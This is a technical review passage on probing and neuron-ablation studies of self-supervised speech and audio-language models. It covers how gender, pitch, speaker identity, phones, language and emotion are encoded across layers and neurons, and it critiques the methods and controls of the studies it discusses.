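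An experiment on HuBERT supports their explanation. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained two models from scratch, the first to predict clusters of simple acoustic features and the second to predict clusters of the first model's layer-6 vectors. After 250,000 updates each, phones were easiest to decode at layer 5 in the first model and layer 9 in the second. Since only the targets differed, they account for the shift.

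For pitch in hertz, by contrast, $R^2$ in the fully trained HuBERT fell from 0.89 at layer 1 to about 0.69 at layer 8 and was higher again in the layers above. Tanibata and colleagues also labelled each frame as high or low relative to the speaker's own median, which removes the difference between deep and high voices. Scores for this relative pitch were between about 0.80 and 0.86 at every layer. The middle layers seem to lose more information about a voice's pitch in hertz than about whether the pitch is high for that speaker.

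Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) probed eleven models for speaker traits in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, the broadest recent survey of these traits. They used a small nonlinear probe and 212,400 training recordings. Pitch, sorted into three levels, was easiest to read in layers 0 to 3 of every model. Accuracy for gender peaked between layers 3 and 7 in ten of the eleven models but stayed high at all depths. Accuracy for emotion peaked between layers 7 and 15.

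Speaker identity followed a less regular pattern across layers. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024) had found that speaker information peaked at an intermediate layer and then dropped, and suggested that the final layers discard it. In several of the larger models that Chiu and colleagues probed, accuracy dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. In wav2vec 2.0 Large, it peaked at layer 19 of 24.

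Some of these accuracies look better than they are. Chiu and colleagues split their training and validation data by recording, not by speaker, so a probe could learn that a familiar voice belongs to a woman without learning what distinguishes women's voices in general. For emotion, the best layers scored 92 to 96 percent, but a probe that always answered "neutral" would score about 84 percent, because that share of the corpus comes from datasets whose recordings are all labeled "neutral".

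*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma-4-12B, a language model that takes in raw audio without a separate speech encoder. The study avoided the first problem for gender by testing on speakers the probe had not seen. The gender probe still scored 0.998 on macro-F1, which weights every class equally, and probes trained on shuffled labels did far worse. The table lists peak layers from this study and the other two recent ones. The phone results for the Base models come from Tanibata and colleagues.

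| Model | Blocks | Pitch | Gender | Speaker identity | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base | 12 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 12 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7–8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 24 | 1 | 19 | 19 | – |
| WavLM Large | 24 | 3 | 4 | 3 | – |
| Gemma-4-12B | 48 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 11 |

The exact peaks in the table matter less than they may appear to. In Gemma, the gender score peaked at layer 8 but was at least 95 percent of its maximum from layer 1 to layer 33, so calling layer 8 the location of gender would be misleading.

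A low score is also weak evidence that a property is absent. At Gemma's layer 0, the pitch probe had an $R^2$ of −0.02, slightly worse than guessing the average. Layer 0 is a linear projection of 40 milliseconds of waveform, enough for four cycles of a 100 Hz voice, so it very likely contains the pitch, but in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. By layer 4, $R^2$ was 0.93. The model had made the pitch easier to extract, without necessarily adding information about it.

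Models also differ in what probes can read from the deeper layers. In Gemma's last layer, the gender probe still scored 0.998, while speaker identification had fallen from 99.7 percent to about chance. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that age, gender and emotion were easy to read in layers 0 to 6 of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. At layer 7, accuracy on these properties dropped and accuracy on the intent of spoken commands jumped. Accuracy on age, gender and emotion then kept falling towards chance. These probes had only 100 samples per label, so they may have missed a weaker signal in the deep layers.

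### Mapping activation patterns without a classifier

Lin and colleagues compared layers without training a probe. They used their activation counts to turn each phone into a binary pattern, with a one for every neuron active in more than 1 percent of the phone's frames. Splitting the 39 phones by gender gives 78 of these patterns, and splitting the 30 voiced phones by pitch range gives 90.

Multidimensional scaling then places the patterns as points on a map with few dimensions, keeping the distances between points as close as possible to the differences between patterns. A silhouette score measures how well the groups separate on the map. For each point, let $a$ be the average distance to the other points in its own group and $b$ the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. Then

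$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the layer's score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and around 0 when they overlap.

In MelHuBERT, the three phone classes formed clear clusters at every layer, with the highest silhouette score at layer 8. Gender and pitch formed tight clusters only in the first two layers and the last one. Lin and colleagues say these results are consistent with earlier layer-wise studies. The newer probes agree reasonably well for phones and pitch. In HuBERT, phones peaked at layer 9, and pitch in hertz was easiest to read at the bottom of the network and hardest at layer 8. The match for phones is looser than the layer numbers suggest, because the silhouette score covers three broad classes, while the probe had to distinguish 38 phones.

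The two methods give different results for gender. Probes could identify it at every depth, including the middle layers, where MelHuBERT's clusters are loose. The results differ more for wav2vec 2.0. When Lin and colleagues compared the best layer of each model, wav2vec 2.0 scored particularly low for both gender and pitch. But Chiu and colleagues' probes identified gender from wav2vec 2.0 Base with 99.1 percent validation accuracy and pitch level with 93.2 percent, slightly better than from HuBERT Base.

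Both results can be right, because the silhouette score depends on how much gender changes a pattern compared with everything else that changes it. Suppose that any two phones differ in 60 neurons, and that for every phone the same ten additional neurons are active for women and inactive for men. Take the number of differing neurons as the distance and skip the scaling step. The female [ah] is then 60 away from every other female phone, 10 away from the male [ah] and 70 away from the other 38 male phones. This gives

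$$a=60,\qquad b=\frac{10+38\times 70}{39}\approx 68.5,\qquad s\approx 0.12$$

The clusters overlap heavily by this measure, although any one of the ten neurons would identify the gender perfectly. A low silhouette score therefore means gender accounts for little of the variation between patterns, but a probe may still detect it easily. Nobody has tested whether this happens in wav2vec 2.0. The probes were also applied to the blocks' outputs instead of the feedforward neurons, which could explain part of the difference.

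The fine-tuned models fit this account. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned MelHuBERT to identify speakers in VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity recordings, the gender and pitch clusters became much tighter, plausibly because learning to tell voices apart makes voice a larger share of the variation. Fine-tuning on phone recognition did not significantly improve the phone score. Lin and colleagues infer that the phone patterns changed little, but the score could also stay similar if different neurons came to separate the phones equally well.

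### Ranking units by a probe's weights

*What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?* (Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali, 2021) uses probes to look inside the layers of four networks. Two are convolutional networks, one trained to identify Arabic dialects and the other to recognize speakers, and two are transformers trained to reconstruct masked audio. The paper's "neurons" are coordinates, the individual numbers in a layer's output, not hidden units of a feedforward layer.

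They joined the outputs of all layers into one long vector, averaged it over each recording and trained a linear probe on it. They then ranked the coordinates by the absolute value of their probe weights, largest first. To test the ranking, they kept 20 percent of the coordinates, set the rest to zero in the probe's input and measured the same probe's accuracy again. They also looked for a minimal set by training new probes on more and more of the top coordinates until accuracy came within about one percentage point of the full probe's. Always guessing the more common gender label gives 56.7 percent accuracy.

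| Coordinates available to the gender probe | Dialect network | Speaker network | 3-layer transformer | 12-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.20 | 96.79 | 99.16 | 98.14 |
| Top 20%, same probe | 98.23 | 97.58 | 95.43 | 93.65 |
| Random 20%, same probe | 98.06 | 87.08 | 95.93 | 92.64 |
| Bottom 20%, same probe | 53.36 | 58.65 | 77.13 | 55.87 |
| Size of minimal set | 5% | 50% | 15% | 10% |
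| Minimal set, new probe | 98.68 | 96.54 | 98.32 | 98.14 |
| Random set of that size, new probe | 94.65 | 95.28 | 97.44 | 87.99 |

In three of the four models, a probe using a random fifth of the coordinates predicted gender about as well as one using the top fifth. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that gender information is redundant, meaning that a small set of coordinates from almost anywhere in the network is enough to predict gender.

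The poor results for the bottom fifth are less informative than they look. Those coordinates have the smallest weights in the probe used for the test, so that probe could hardly have done well with them, although a new probe might have.

The minimal sets also depend on the probe. The minimal set for gender contains half of the speaker network's coordinates, but this probably reflects how the new probes trained more than how widely the network spreads information about gender. The original probe scored 97.58 with only the top 20 percent of coordinates, which is better than with all of them, and with a new probe, a random half did almost as well as the top half. Chowdhury and colleagues instead suggest that gender needs half of the coordinates because the network uses it to tell speakers apart, so the information is not redundant.

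Voice identity was easy to decode only from the speaker network's last layer. For English, the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often, was 6.81 percent with the whole layer and 6.96 percent with either the top 75 percent of its coordinates or a random 75 percent. Chowdhury and colleagues take this to mean that all coordinates in the layer are relevant. However, any two sets of that size share at least two thirds of their members, so similar scores are expected. Removing a quarter of the layer also raised the error only slightly, which suggests some redundancy here as well.

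The study also found that about 40 percent of the speaker network's voice-identity coordinates were among its gender coordinates. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this overlap to the network's training, since recognizing a speaker involves gender. However, if the gender list was the minimal set covering half the network, about 50 percent of the voice-identity coordinates would be in it by chance, even if the two lists were unrelated.

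In the 12-layer transformer, about 86 percent of the minimal gender set was in the last three layers, whereas layer-wise probes of other models usually found that gender peaked in much lower layers. These results come from different models, and the two kinds of probe address different questions. A probe that takes all layers as input can put its weight on the coordinates that are easiest to use and ignore others that would have worked almost as well.

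### Separating the probe from the ranking

Testing a neuron ranking with the probe that produced it confuses how well the method ranks neurons with how well the probe classifies. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They predicted word attributes such as tense, number and grammatical gender from the representations of multilingual BERT, a text model with 768 coordinates per layer. The experiment covered nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers, which gave 156 configurations because not every language has every attribute.

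They compared three rankings. LINEAR trains a linear probe and ranks coordinates by the size of their weights, much as in the speech study. GAUSSIAN assumes that the coordinates follow a normal distribution for each label, and adds one coordinate at a time, always the one that most improves its own predictions. PROBELESS needs no classifier. It calculates the average vector $q(z)$ for each label $z$ and ranks coordinates by how far these averages lie apart:

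$$r=\sum_{z,z'}\left|q(z)-q(z')\right|$$

PROBELESS is the most similar of the three to the activation counts of Lin and colleagues, since both compare each unit's typical behaviour across groups. But PROBELESS uses the size of the difference and does not set a threshold for counting a unit as active.

Antverg and Belinkov then tested each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe. They also tested a reversed version of each ranking, with the worst coordinates first, and a random order, making 14 combinations of ranking and probe. If a probe's accuracy measured the quality of the ranking, then with either probe, any proper ranking would give higher accuracy than the random order, and any reversed ranking would give lower accuracy.

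Only about half of the configurations followed this pattern. In some of the others, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own top coordinates. In others, the Gaussian probe failed, and the linear probe beat it even when the linear probe used bad rankings. For small sets of coordinates, the linear probe did better with coordinates from the Gaussian probe's ranking than with those from its own.

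Some of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorization. To detect this, Antverg and Belinkov measured selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on labels assigned to words at random. A probe can get random labels right only by memorizing which word has which label. Beyond a certain number of coordinates, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one in every configuration. In speech, the same risk arises when a gender probe is trained and tested on the same speakers.

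### Readable information and used information

The second pitfall is to assume that a model uses whatever a probe can read. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by changing the top-ranked coordinates and checking which word the model then predicted. A successful change altered only the chosen attribute, for example turning "sleeps" into "slept".

In most configurations, setting about 400 of the 768 coordinates to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not change the output. When errors did appear, they were mostly unrelated to the attribute, and the choice of ranking made no clear difference.

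Moving the coordinates towards the values typical of another label worked much better. For each selected coordinate $i$, the new value was

$$h_i+\alpha_i\left(q_i(z')-q_i(z)\right)$$

where $z$ is the word's present label, $z'$ is the target label and $\alpha_i$ ranges from 8 for the top-ranked coordinate down to 0 for the lowest. For grammatical gender in Spanish at layer 2, moving the top 50 PROBELESS coordinates made 49 percent of predictions wrong, and 37 percent were wrong in the intended way. Zeroing the same 50 gave 1 percent and 0 percent.

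The rankings that did best in probing tests were not the best for controlling the model. GAUSSIAN was strongest in many of the probing tests, but it usually changed the fewest predictions in the intended way. PROBELESS trailed GAUSSIAN and LINEAR in the probing tests, but it usually changed the most predictions as intended, and with fewer coordinates. In a second text model, XLM-R, PROBELESS had no clear lead over LINEAR, but GAUSSIAN was still behind both.

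PROBELESS may have an advantage partly because of how the intervention works. The intervention moves each coordinate in proportion to the difference between the two averages, and PROBELESS picks the coordinates where that difference is largest, so it changes the vector more for the same number of coordinates. Comparing the rankings after equally large changes would be a fairer test. It is harder to explain this way why GAUSSIAN does worse than LINEAR, since neither selects directly for that difference.

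### What a probe can say about one neuron

If a probe reads a single neuron and predicts gender better than its controls on new speakers, that neuron's activation carries information about gender. A large weight in a probe that reads thousands of neurons does not establish even this much. Suppose that $g$ is 1 for a female speaker and −1 for a male one, and that $n$ is background noise unrelated to gender. Two neurons have the activations

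$$A=g+n,\qquad B=n$$

The probe $A-B$ recovers the gender exactly and gives both neurons weights of equal size, so they tie for first in the ranking. But neuron $B$ alone carries no information about gender, and PROBELESS would rank it last because its average is the same for women and men. A small weight can also mislead. Unless the researchers first put all neurons on the same scale, a neuron whose activations are ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the probe.

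A property may also lie along a direction that involves many coordinates. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, looked for the directions in which WavLM's layer-6 vectors vary most between recordings. Position along the first direction tracked both pitch and gender. Each direction is a weighted sum of all the coordinates, so a direction can track pitch even if no single coordinate does. El Kheir, Ali and Chowdhury (2024), in *Speech Representation Analysis Based on Inter- and Intra-Model Similarities*, report that speech models learn similar subspaces but do not assign similar concepts to individual units.

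This is a bigger problem for coordinates than for feedforward neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so each neuron is a distinct step in the model's computation, whereas no comparable step singles out each coordinate of a layer's output. The results of Chowdhury and colleagues and of Antverg and Belinkov are for coordinates, so their numbers may not hold for feedforward neurons, although both pitfalls apply to any ranked units.

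Janse van Rensburg and colleagues also shifted recordings along these directions and turned the result back into sound with a separately trained network. Moving along the first direction changed the average pitch from about 100 to 300 Hz, but loudness by only about 5 decibels. The first direction also correlated with jitter, which measures how unsteady a voice's pitch is, and another direction correlated with shimmer, the equivalent for loudness. Shifting along these directions did not systematically change jitter or shimmer, so the correlations alone did not show which properties would change.

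## Evidence from switching neurons off: gender, sound class and language

Researchers test whether a model uses a set of neurons by removing them and measuring what gets worse. If the neurons on the female list matter specifically for female speech, removing them should raise the error for women and leave the error for men almost unchanged. Activation counts and probes cannot show whether the model uses the neurons, because neither method changes the model.

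### Self-effect, cross-effect and the random control

Let $\Delta_{A\to B}$ be the rise in error on group $B$ from removing the neurons of group $A$. The self-effect is $\Delta_{A\to A}$, and the cross-effect is $\Delta_{A\to B}$ for a different group $B$. The random control is the rise in error from removing as many randomly chosen neurons. A large self-effect means little by itself, since removing enough neurons of any kind will damage a model.

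Comparing the effect on the target group with the cross-effect on the other group helps, but a single ablation can still mislead. Suppose removing the female neurons raises the error by 15 points for women and 3 points for men. The neurons may matter more for female speech, or the model may have been trained on fewer women and recognize their speech less robustly, so that any damage causes more errors on their recordings.

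Removing the male neurons in a separate test distinguishes these explanations. If women's recordings are more fragile, performance should again fall more for women than for men. If it falls more for men, fragility cannot explain both results. This would be what is known in neuropsychology as a double dissociation, which researchers look for in pairs of patients who have each lost an ability the other has kept. The lengths of the neuron lists alone cannot explain this pattern either, because a longer list would do more damage to both groups.

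The random control tests whether it matters which neurons are removed, but only if the random neurons are otherwise similar to the chosen ones. Zeroing a neuron that is hardly ever active changes little, so a random set full of such neurons is easy to beat. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, therefore used two controls in their study of audio-language models. One was 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in every layer as the chosen set, and the other was 20 sets that also matched its activation levels. Seven of their 24 chosen sets beat the ordinary random sets, and six of those also beat the activity-matched ones. For the seventh, most of the activity-matched sets had a larger effect than the chosen neurons, and in the opposite direction.

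### Erasing male and female neurons

Lin and colleagues ran the two-way test for gender. They fine-tuned MelHuBERT to identify speakers in VoxCeleb1, found the male and female group neurons in the fine-tuned model, and set the value vectors of one group at a time to zero. The table shows the rise in the identification error rate, in percentage points.

| Neurons erased | Rise in error for men | Rise in error for women |
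|---|---|---|
| Male | 22.43 | 2.24 |
| Female | 4.10 | 18.58 |

This is a clear double dissociation. The numbers can't be explained by multiplying the damage each list does by the fragility of each group, because men would have to be ten times as fragile as women in the top row and about a fifth as fragile in the bottom row.

The paper has no random control, reports no repeated runs, and gives neither the number of neurons erased nor the error rates before erasure. The missing control matters less than it would for a single ablation, because each list of neurons partly serves as a control for the other. Men lost 22.43 points without the male neurons and only 4.10 without the female ones, so general damage probably accounts for a small part of the effect.

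The other missing details are harder to infer. Without the list lengths, we cannot tell whether the effect required switching off a few dozen neurons or a large share of the model, or why performance fell more for men than for women. The difference between the two cross-effects could be noise, since there are no repeated runs. We also cannot tell how much ability remained without knowing the starting error rates. Lin and colleagues write in their introduction that the model fails to identify female speakers after the intervention, which is probably too strong. Even the frozen MelHuBERT, with only a linear head trained on top, had an error rate of 36 percent. If the fine-tuned model started with an error rate no higher than this for women, it still identified the speaker in almost half of their recordings after the intervention.

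The way the neurons were chosen also makes a dissociation more likely. A neuron on the male list is active more often for men, so zeroing it tends to alter the vectors of male recordings more. If any alteration of that size causes mistakes, the model will make more mistakes on male recordings even if the neurons have nothing to do with gender. Random neurons do not test for this, because they are about equally active for both groups. Made-up genders would be a better control here too. If zeroing the neurons chosen for them produced as strong a dissociation, the result for real genders would not be specific to gender.

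### When the model only changes its preferred answer

Ablation can also produce a dissociation by biasing the model toward one answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues point out that in a task with two classes, any neurons that move the decision boundary will look specific to one class. They tested models on classifying speakers as cognitively healthy or impaired from recordings of them describing a picture. In Kimi-Audio, they removed the 0.5 percent of neurons whose activation rates most favored healthy speakers. This changed 88 percent of the correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16 percent when they removed random sets of neurons.

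This is a very large self-effect by the usual measure, but the model ranked the speakers in much the same order as before (rank correlation 0.93). Adding one constant to every speaker's score accounted for 91 percent of the mean squared change. So the neurons mostly affected how readily the model answered "healthy", and had much less effect on its ability to tell the speakers apart. Neurons selected from recordings alone also shifted the answers when the model received only a written transcript, so they did more than process sound.

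Switching off gender neurons chosen by the same method changed the models' scores for gender far more than switching off random neurons did, but not always in the direction expected from their group.

Speaker identification has many possible answers, but a similar shift could occur there. Suppose that erasing the female neurons lowers every female candidate's score by the same amount. The model will then mistake some women for men, although it can still tell the women apart. Counting how many of the new errors confuse a woman with a man would show whether this happened. If most of the misidentified women were confused with other women, the neurons would seem to carry details of individual voices. Lin and colleagues report only the overall error rates.

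The paper suggests that someone could protect a speaker's privacy by finding the neurons associated with that speaker and erasing the speaker's information without affecting the model's performance on others, but it leaves this to future work. The gender result does not show that this would work. The selection method would also have to change, because it finds few neurons when there are many groups.

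Even a high error rate would not show that the information was gone, because someone could train a new classifier on what remains. The study of cognitive impairment by Zhao, Sun and colleagues suggests this would work, because classifiers trained on random sets of neurons predicted a speaker's diagnosis about as well as classifiers trained on the sets that controlled the model's answers. A privacy test would have to show that a new speaker classifier trained after the erasure fails.

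### Comparing one task with others

A later study with the same first author, *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), supplies some of the missing measurements. It tested three models that answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. For each label, such as "female", it ranked neurons by how much higher their average activation was for that label than for the others. It made one ranking from recordings and another from written sentences such as "The speaker is female", and kept the neurons near the top of both.

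They then zeroed the neurons for all labels of a task together and kept enlarging the set. For each task, they recorded the set size at which accuracy fell by more than 10 percent of its starting value and stayed down for the rest of the sweep. The table gives that size first for the task whose neurons they zeroed, then for the other tasks.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-Omni | DeSTA2.5-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
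|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1,255 / 264,115 | 317 / 93,948 | 74,073 / 251,664 |
| Spoken language | 3,817 / 107,461 | 5,430 / 5,430 | 19,538 / 102,782 |
| Animal sound | 1,745 / 36,014 | 5,973 / 5,973 | 984 / 123,275 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing 1,255 gender neurons, about 0.2 percent of the model's 530,432, was enough to impair gender recognition. The other tasks were not impaired until the set included about half of all neurons. This gap is much more informative than a drop at one arbitrary set size. The sizes at which impairment began are approximate, because the researchers roughly doubled the cutoff that determined the set at each step.

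The gender result is much weaker for Audio Flamingo 3. When Lin, Yang and colleagues resampled the test questions 2,000 times, gender recognition declined before the other tasks in only 39 percent of the resamples for this model, compared with 100 percent for the other two models.

Switching neurons off in DeSTA2.5-Audio had no selective effect for spoken language or animal sounds. Transcripts plausibly explain the language result, because the model also receives a written transcript whenever its software detects speech. At least 83 percent of the transcripts revealed the spoken language, so the model could answer from the text alone. Transcripts do not explain the animal result, since 94 percent of the animal clips had none.

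The study removed male and female neurons together, so it shows that gender recognition depends on the combined set, but not that either list serves one gender. A model that started answering "male" every time would also count as impaired. The same limit applies to emotion recognition, which declined before the other tasks in all three models. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman instead removed the neurons for one emotion at a time.

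### Sound classes in a general audio model

*What Do Neurons Listen To?*, by Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, tested neurons for finer classes, including emotions and music genres. Their model learned by predicting hidden parts of recordings of all kinds. They selected neurons by entropy, following Tang and colleagues, with three filters:

1. Drop the 5 percent of neurons that are active least often.
2. Keep the neurons with the lowest entropy, usually the lowest 1 percent, or 2 percent for two collections of everyday sounds.
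3. Assign a neuron to a class if its activation rate for that class is in the top 5 percent.

The results of such filters depend heavily on the thresholds, as *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* notes about the original method.

Across eight collections of speech, music and other sounds, the method found neurons for an average of 100 percent of the classes, after rounding. In a model of the same design trained on labelled sounds, the average was 87 percent. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that training on a fixed set of labels hinders the development of neurons for new classes. Most of the gap comes from three collections, especially the celebrity interviews, where the label-trained model's coverage was 49 percent and many classes had only a few recordings. That model's score of 75 percent on ten music genres cannot come from a single count, since seven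 genres would be 70 percent and eight would be 80.

Many of these neurons are also only loosely "class-specific". For a collection of six spoken languages, the self-supervised model had an average of 199 neurons per language, or about 1,195 entries across the six lists. The second filter lets through at most about 370 neurons, so each must appear on more than three of the six lists on average.

The researchers chose neurons that two classes shared and zeroed them while a trained classifier was running. On a dataset of acted emotions, they removed 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness. Accuracy fell for both emotions and changed only slightly for the others, while removing 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. This result is expected if the model uses the shared neurons for anger and happiness. However, it is only a single dissociation, because the researchers did not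 also remove neurons for another emotion, such as sadness, and check that accuracy for anger and happiness held up.

In the music experiment, by contrast, removing 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz raised accuracy on country and pop, while removing random neurons had no effect. The model had classified classical and jazz perfectly before the ablation, and the paper mentions no loss for either, so the only reported effects are on genres other than the two that share these neurons. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the model had relied too much on these neurons and so had misclassified some country and pop.

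That explanation is reasonable, but it came after the result. If a loss for the targeted classes and a gain for other classes both count as confirmation, almost any change would confirm that the neurons belong to their classes. Ablation may also have done damage that accuracy could not detect, because a clip that the model classifies very confidently can lose much of its margin and still receive the right label. Measuring the change in the classifier's scores would reveal this.

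### Language neurons in text and speech

Language allows a fuller comparison, because researchers can remove the neurons of each language in turn and test all the others. Tang and colleagues did this with the text model LLaMA-2 70B, asking it open-ended questions in six languages and having GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. Every language scored lowest when its own neurons were removed. Removing a language's own neurons lowered its score by 1.39 points on average, and removing another language's neurons lowered it by 0.63. Removing random neurons left the average score almost unchanged.

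The cross-effects are too large to ignore, even though the original paper describes the effects on other languages as negligible when measured by next-word prediction. They were largest between related languages. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as low as the 2.50 reached by removing the French neurons, so "Spanish neurons" is a poor description of the set. A comparison with random neurons alone would not have revealed this, because it shows only that the chosen neurons matter, not what they matter for.

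With its neurons for Simplified Chinese switched off, the model answered one question in Traditional Chinese characters mixed with English, so it had lost the writing system more than the language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), a later study of the same kind of neuron, reaches the same conclusion.

Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026), in *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control*, looked for language neurons in SeamlessM4T and Qwen2-Audio, two models that accept both speech and text. They ranked neurons by average precision, which measures how consistently inputs in the target language come first when all inputs are sorted by the neuron's average activation. The score is 1 if every target-language input ranks above all the others. All the speech came from a synthesizer imitating one speaker, so differences between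 voices could not be mistaken for differences between languages.

They looked for neurons that represent the input language by having the models translate everything into English, which kept the output language fixed. They looked for neurons that control the output language by having the models transcribe speech, so that the output language changed with the input.

In SeamlessM4T, only 5 to 7 percent of the representation neurons for speech and text were the same, compared with 14 to 15 percent for random neurons from the same layers and components. The model therefore seems to use largely different neurons to recognize a language in speech and in text. In Qwen2-Audio, the overlap between speech and text neurons was 45 to 47 percent.

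Their "neurons" include units in every part of the network. Most of the German representation neurons in SeamlessM4T's decoder, the part that produces the output, were in the attention components. In Qwen2-Audio, most were in the later feedforward layers.

Nakai and colleagues tried to push the output into another language by setting the activations of the 1,000 highest-ranked and 1,000 lowest-ranked neurons to median values instead of zero. This tests whether the neurons can change the output, not whether the model needs them. The table gives the share of SeamlessM4T's output in the Latin alphabet when they pushed Chinese towards German. "Step 1" and "step 11" are the number of words or word pieces the model had reached when the researchers ranked the neurons.

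| Task | Neurons from step 1 | Neurons from step 11 | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing Chinese speech | 0.55% | 95.58% | 0.47% |
| Repeating Chinese text | 1.89% | 58.96% | 1.79% |

The neurons were identified using speech but also changed the output for written input, so the two tasks share part of the mechanism that sets the output language. The results also depended heavily on when the researchers measured activations. Neurons that distinguished the languages at the first step had almost no influence on which language the model wrote.

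The alphabet is a crude measure of language, since German and French both use the Latin one. When the researchers pushed Japanese speech towards French, 44 percent of the output was in the Latin alphabet, but a language detector assigned French an average probability of only 14 percent. They also read a sample of outputs for German and Chinese. With the neurons from step 11, most words in the transcripts were in the intended language and had the right meaning, but half of the transcripts broke down into repetition.

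The effect was much weaker in Qwen2-Audio, the model whose language neurons lie mainly in feedforward layers. Using the chosen neurons to push German speech towards Chinese put 26 percent of the output in Chinese or Japanese characters, compared with almost none for random neurons. But when the model had to repeat Chinese text and the researchers pushed it towards German, the output was 25 percent Latin script with the chosen neurons and 35 percent with random ones, so the 25 percent is not evidence that the chosen neurons steered the model towards German.

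## Comparing selectors by ablation: emotion neurons in audio-language models

Researchers have many methods, called selectors, for turning activation counts into a list of neurons, and an ablation tests only the list they chose. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman therefore ran the same ablation with four selectors, looking for neurons tied to emotions such as anger and sadness in three language models that accept speech as input. Only the selector changed, so the results show which selectors find neurons that matter for one emotion and not the others.

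### Four scores from one statistic

All four selectors start from the activation probability. For neuron $n$ and emotion $e$, this is the share of tokens at which the neuron is active:

$$P_n(e)=\frac{\text{tokens with a positive gate}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

The count covers only recordings of emotion $e$ that the model identified correctly. The simplest selector ranks neurons by $P_n(e)$ itself. The mean activation difference compares it with the neuron's average over all emotions, $\bar P_n$:

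$$D_n(e)=\left|P_n(e)-\bar P_n\right|$$

The contrastive activation margin compares it with the closest competitor. If $e$ is the emotion for which the neuron is most often active, then

$$M_n(e)=P_n(e)-\max_{e'\neq e}P_n(e')$$

and otherwise the score is zero. The fourth selector is the entropy score from the work on language neurons, which is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in few groups.

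The margin comes from *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025), which looked for neurons tied to 25 cultures in models that answer questions about images. In two of the three models, about a tenth of the neurons had an activation probability whose standard deviation across cultures was larger than its mean. Such a neuron can be far from its average for several cultures at once without being specific to any of them. The margin avoids this problem by comparing the top culture with the runner-up.

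The absolute value in the mean difference causes two more problems. A neuron that is unusually inactive for sadness can score as high for that emotion as one that is unusually active. And if a property has only two groups, the two group means are equally far from their average, so every neuron gets the same score for both groups, and the method would return identical lists for female and male speech.

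### Three neurons ranked four ways

Suppose three neurons have the following activation probabilities, and we want to find neurons for anger.

| Neuron | Anger | Happiness | Neutral | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The four selectors give four different rankings.

| Selector | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Ranking for anger |
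|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Mean difference | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Margin | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Entropy (lowest first) | 1.38 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 3, 2, 1 |

Neuron 1 is active most of the time whatever the emotion, so removing it might do a lot of damage, but probably to the recognition of every emotion. Neuron 2 responds almost equally to anger and happiness. It also has a mean difference of 0.26 for sadness, so the selector could list it as a sadness neuron even though it is rarely active for sad speech.

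Neuron 3 is the most specific to anger, ranking first by both margin and entropy. The margin depends on the difference between rates, while entropy depends on their ratio. If neuron 3's rate for every emotion were a tenth as high, its entropy would still be 0.63, but its margin would drop to 0.028, the lowest of the three neurons.

Entropy gives each neuron a single score rather than one per emotion, so selecting neurons for each emotion requires a second rule. In the culture study, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues kept a pool of low-entropy neurons up to five times as large as the final list, then picked the most active neurons in the pool for each culture. This last step has the same weakness as selecting by activation probability, because a neuron active for several cultures can end up on all of their lists.

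### A large drop need not be specific

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 on three collections of emotional speech: IEMOCAP (conversations between actors), MELD (speech from a television show) and MSP-Podcast. The models had to choose from five numbered emotions. The numbering changed at random from one recording to the next, so a preference for a particular number could not favor any emotion.

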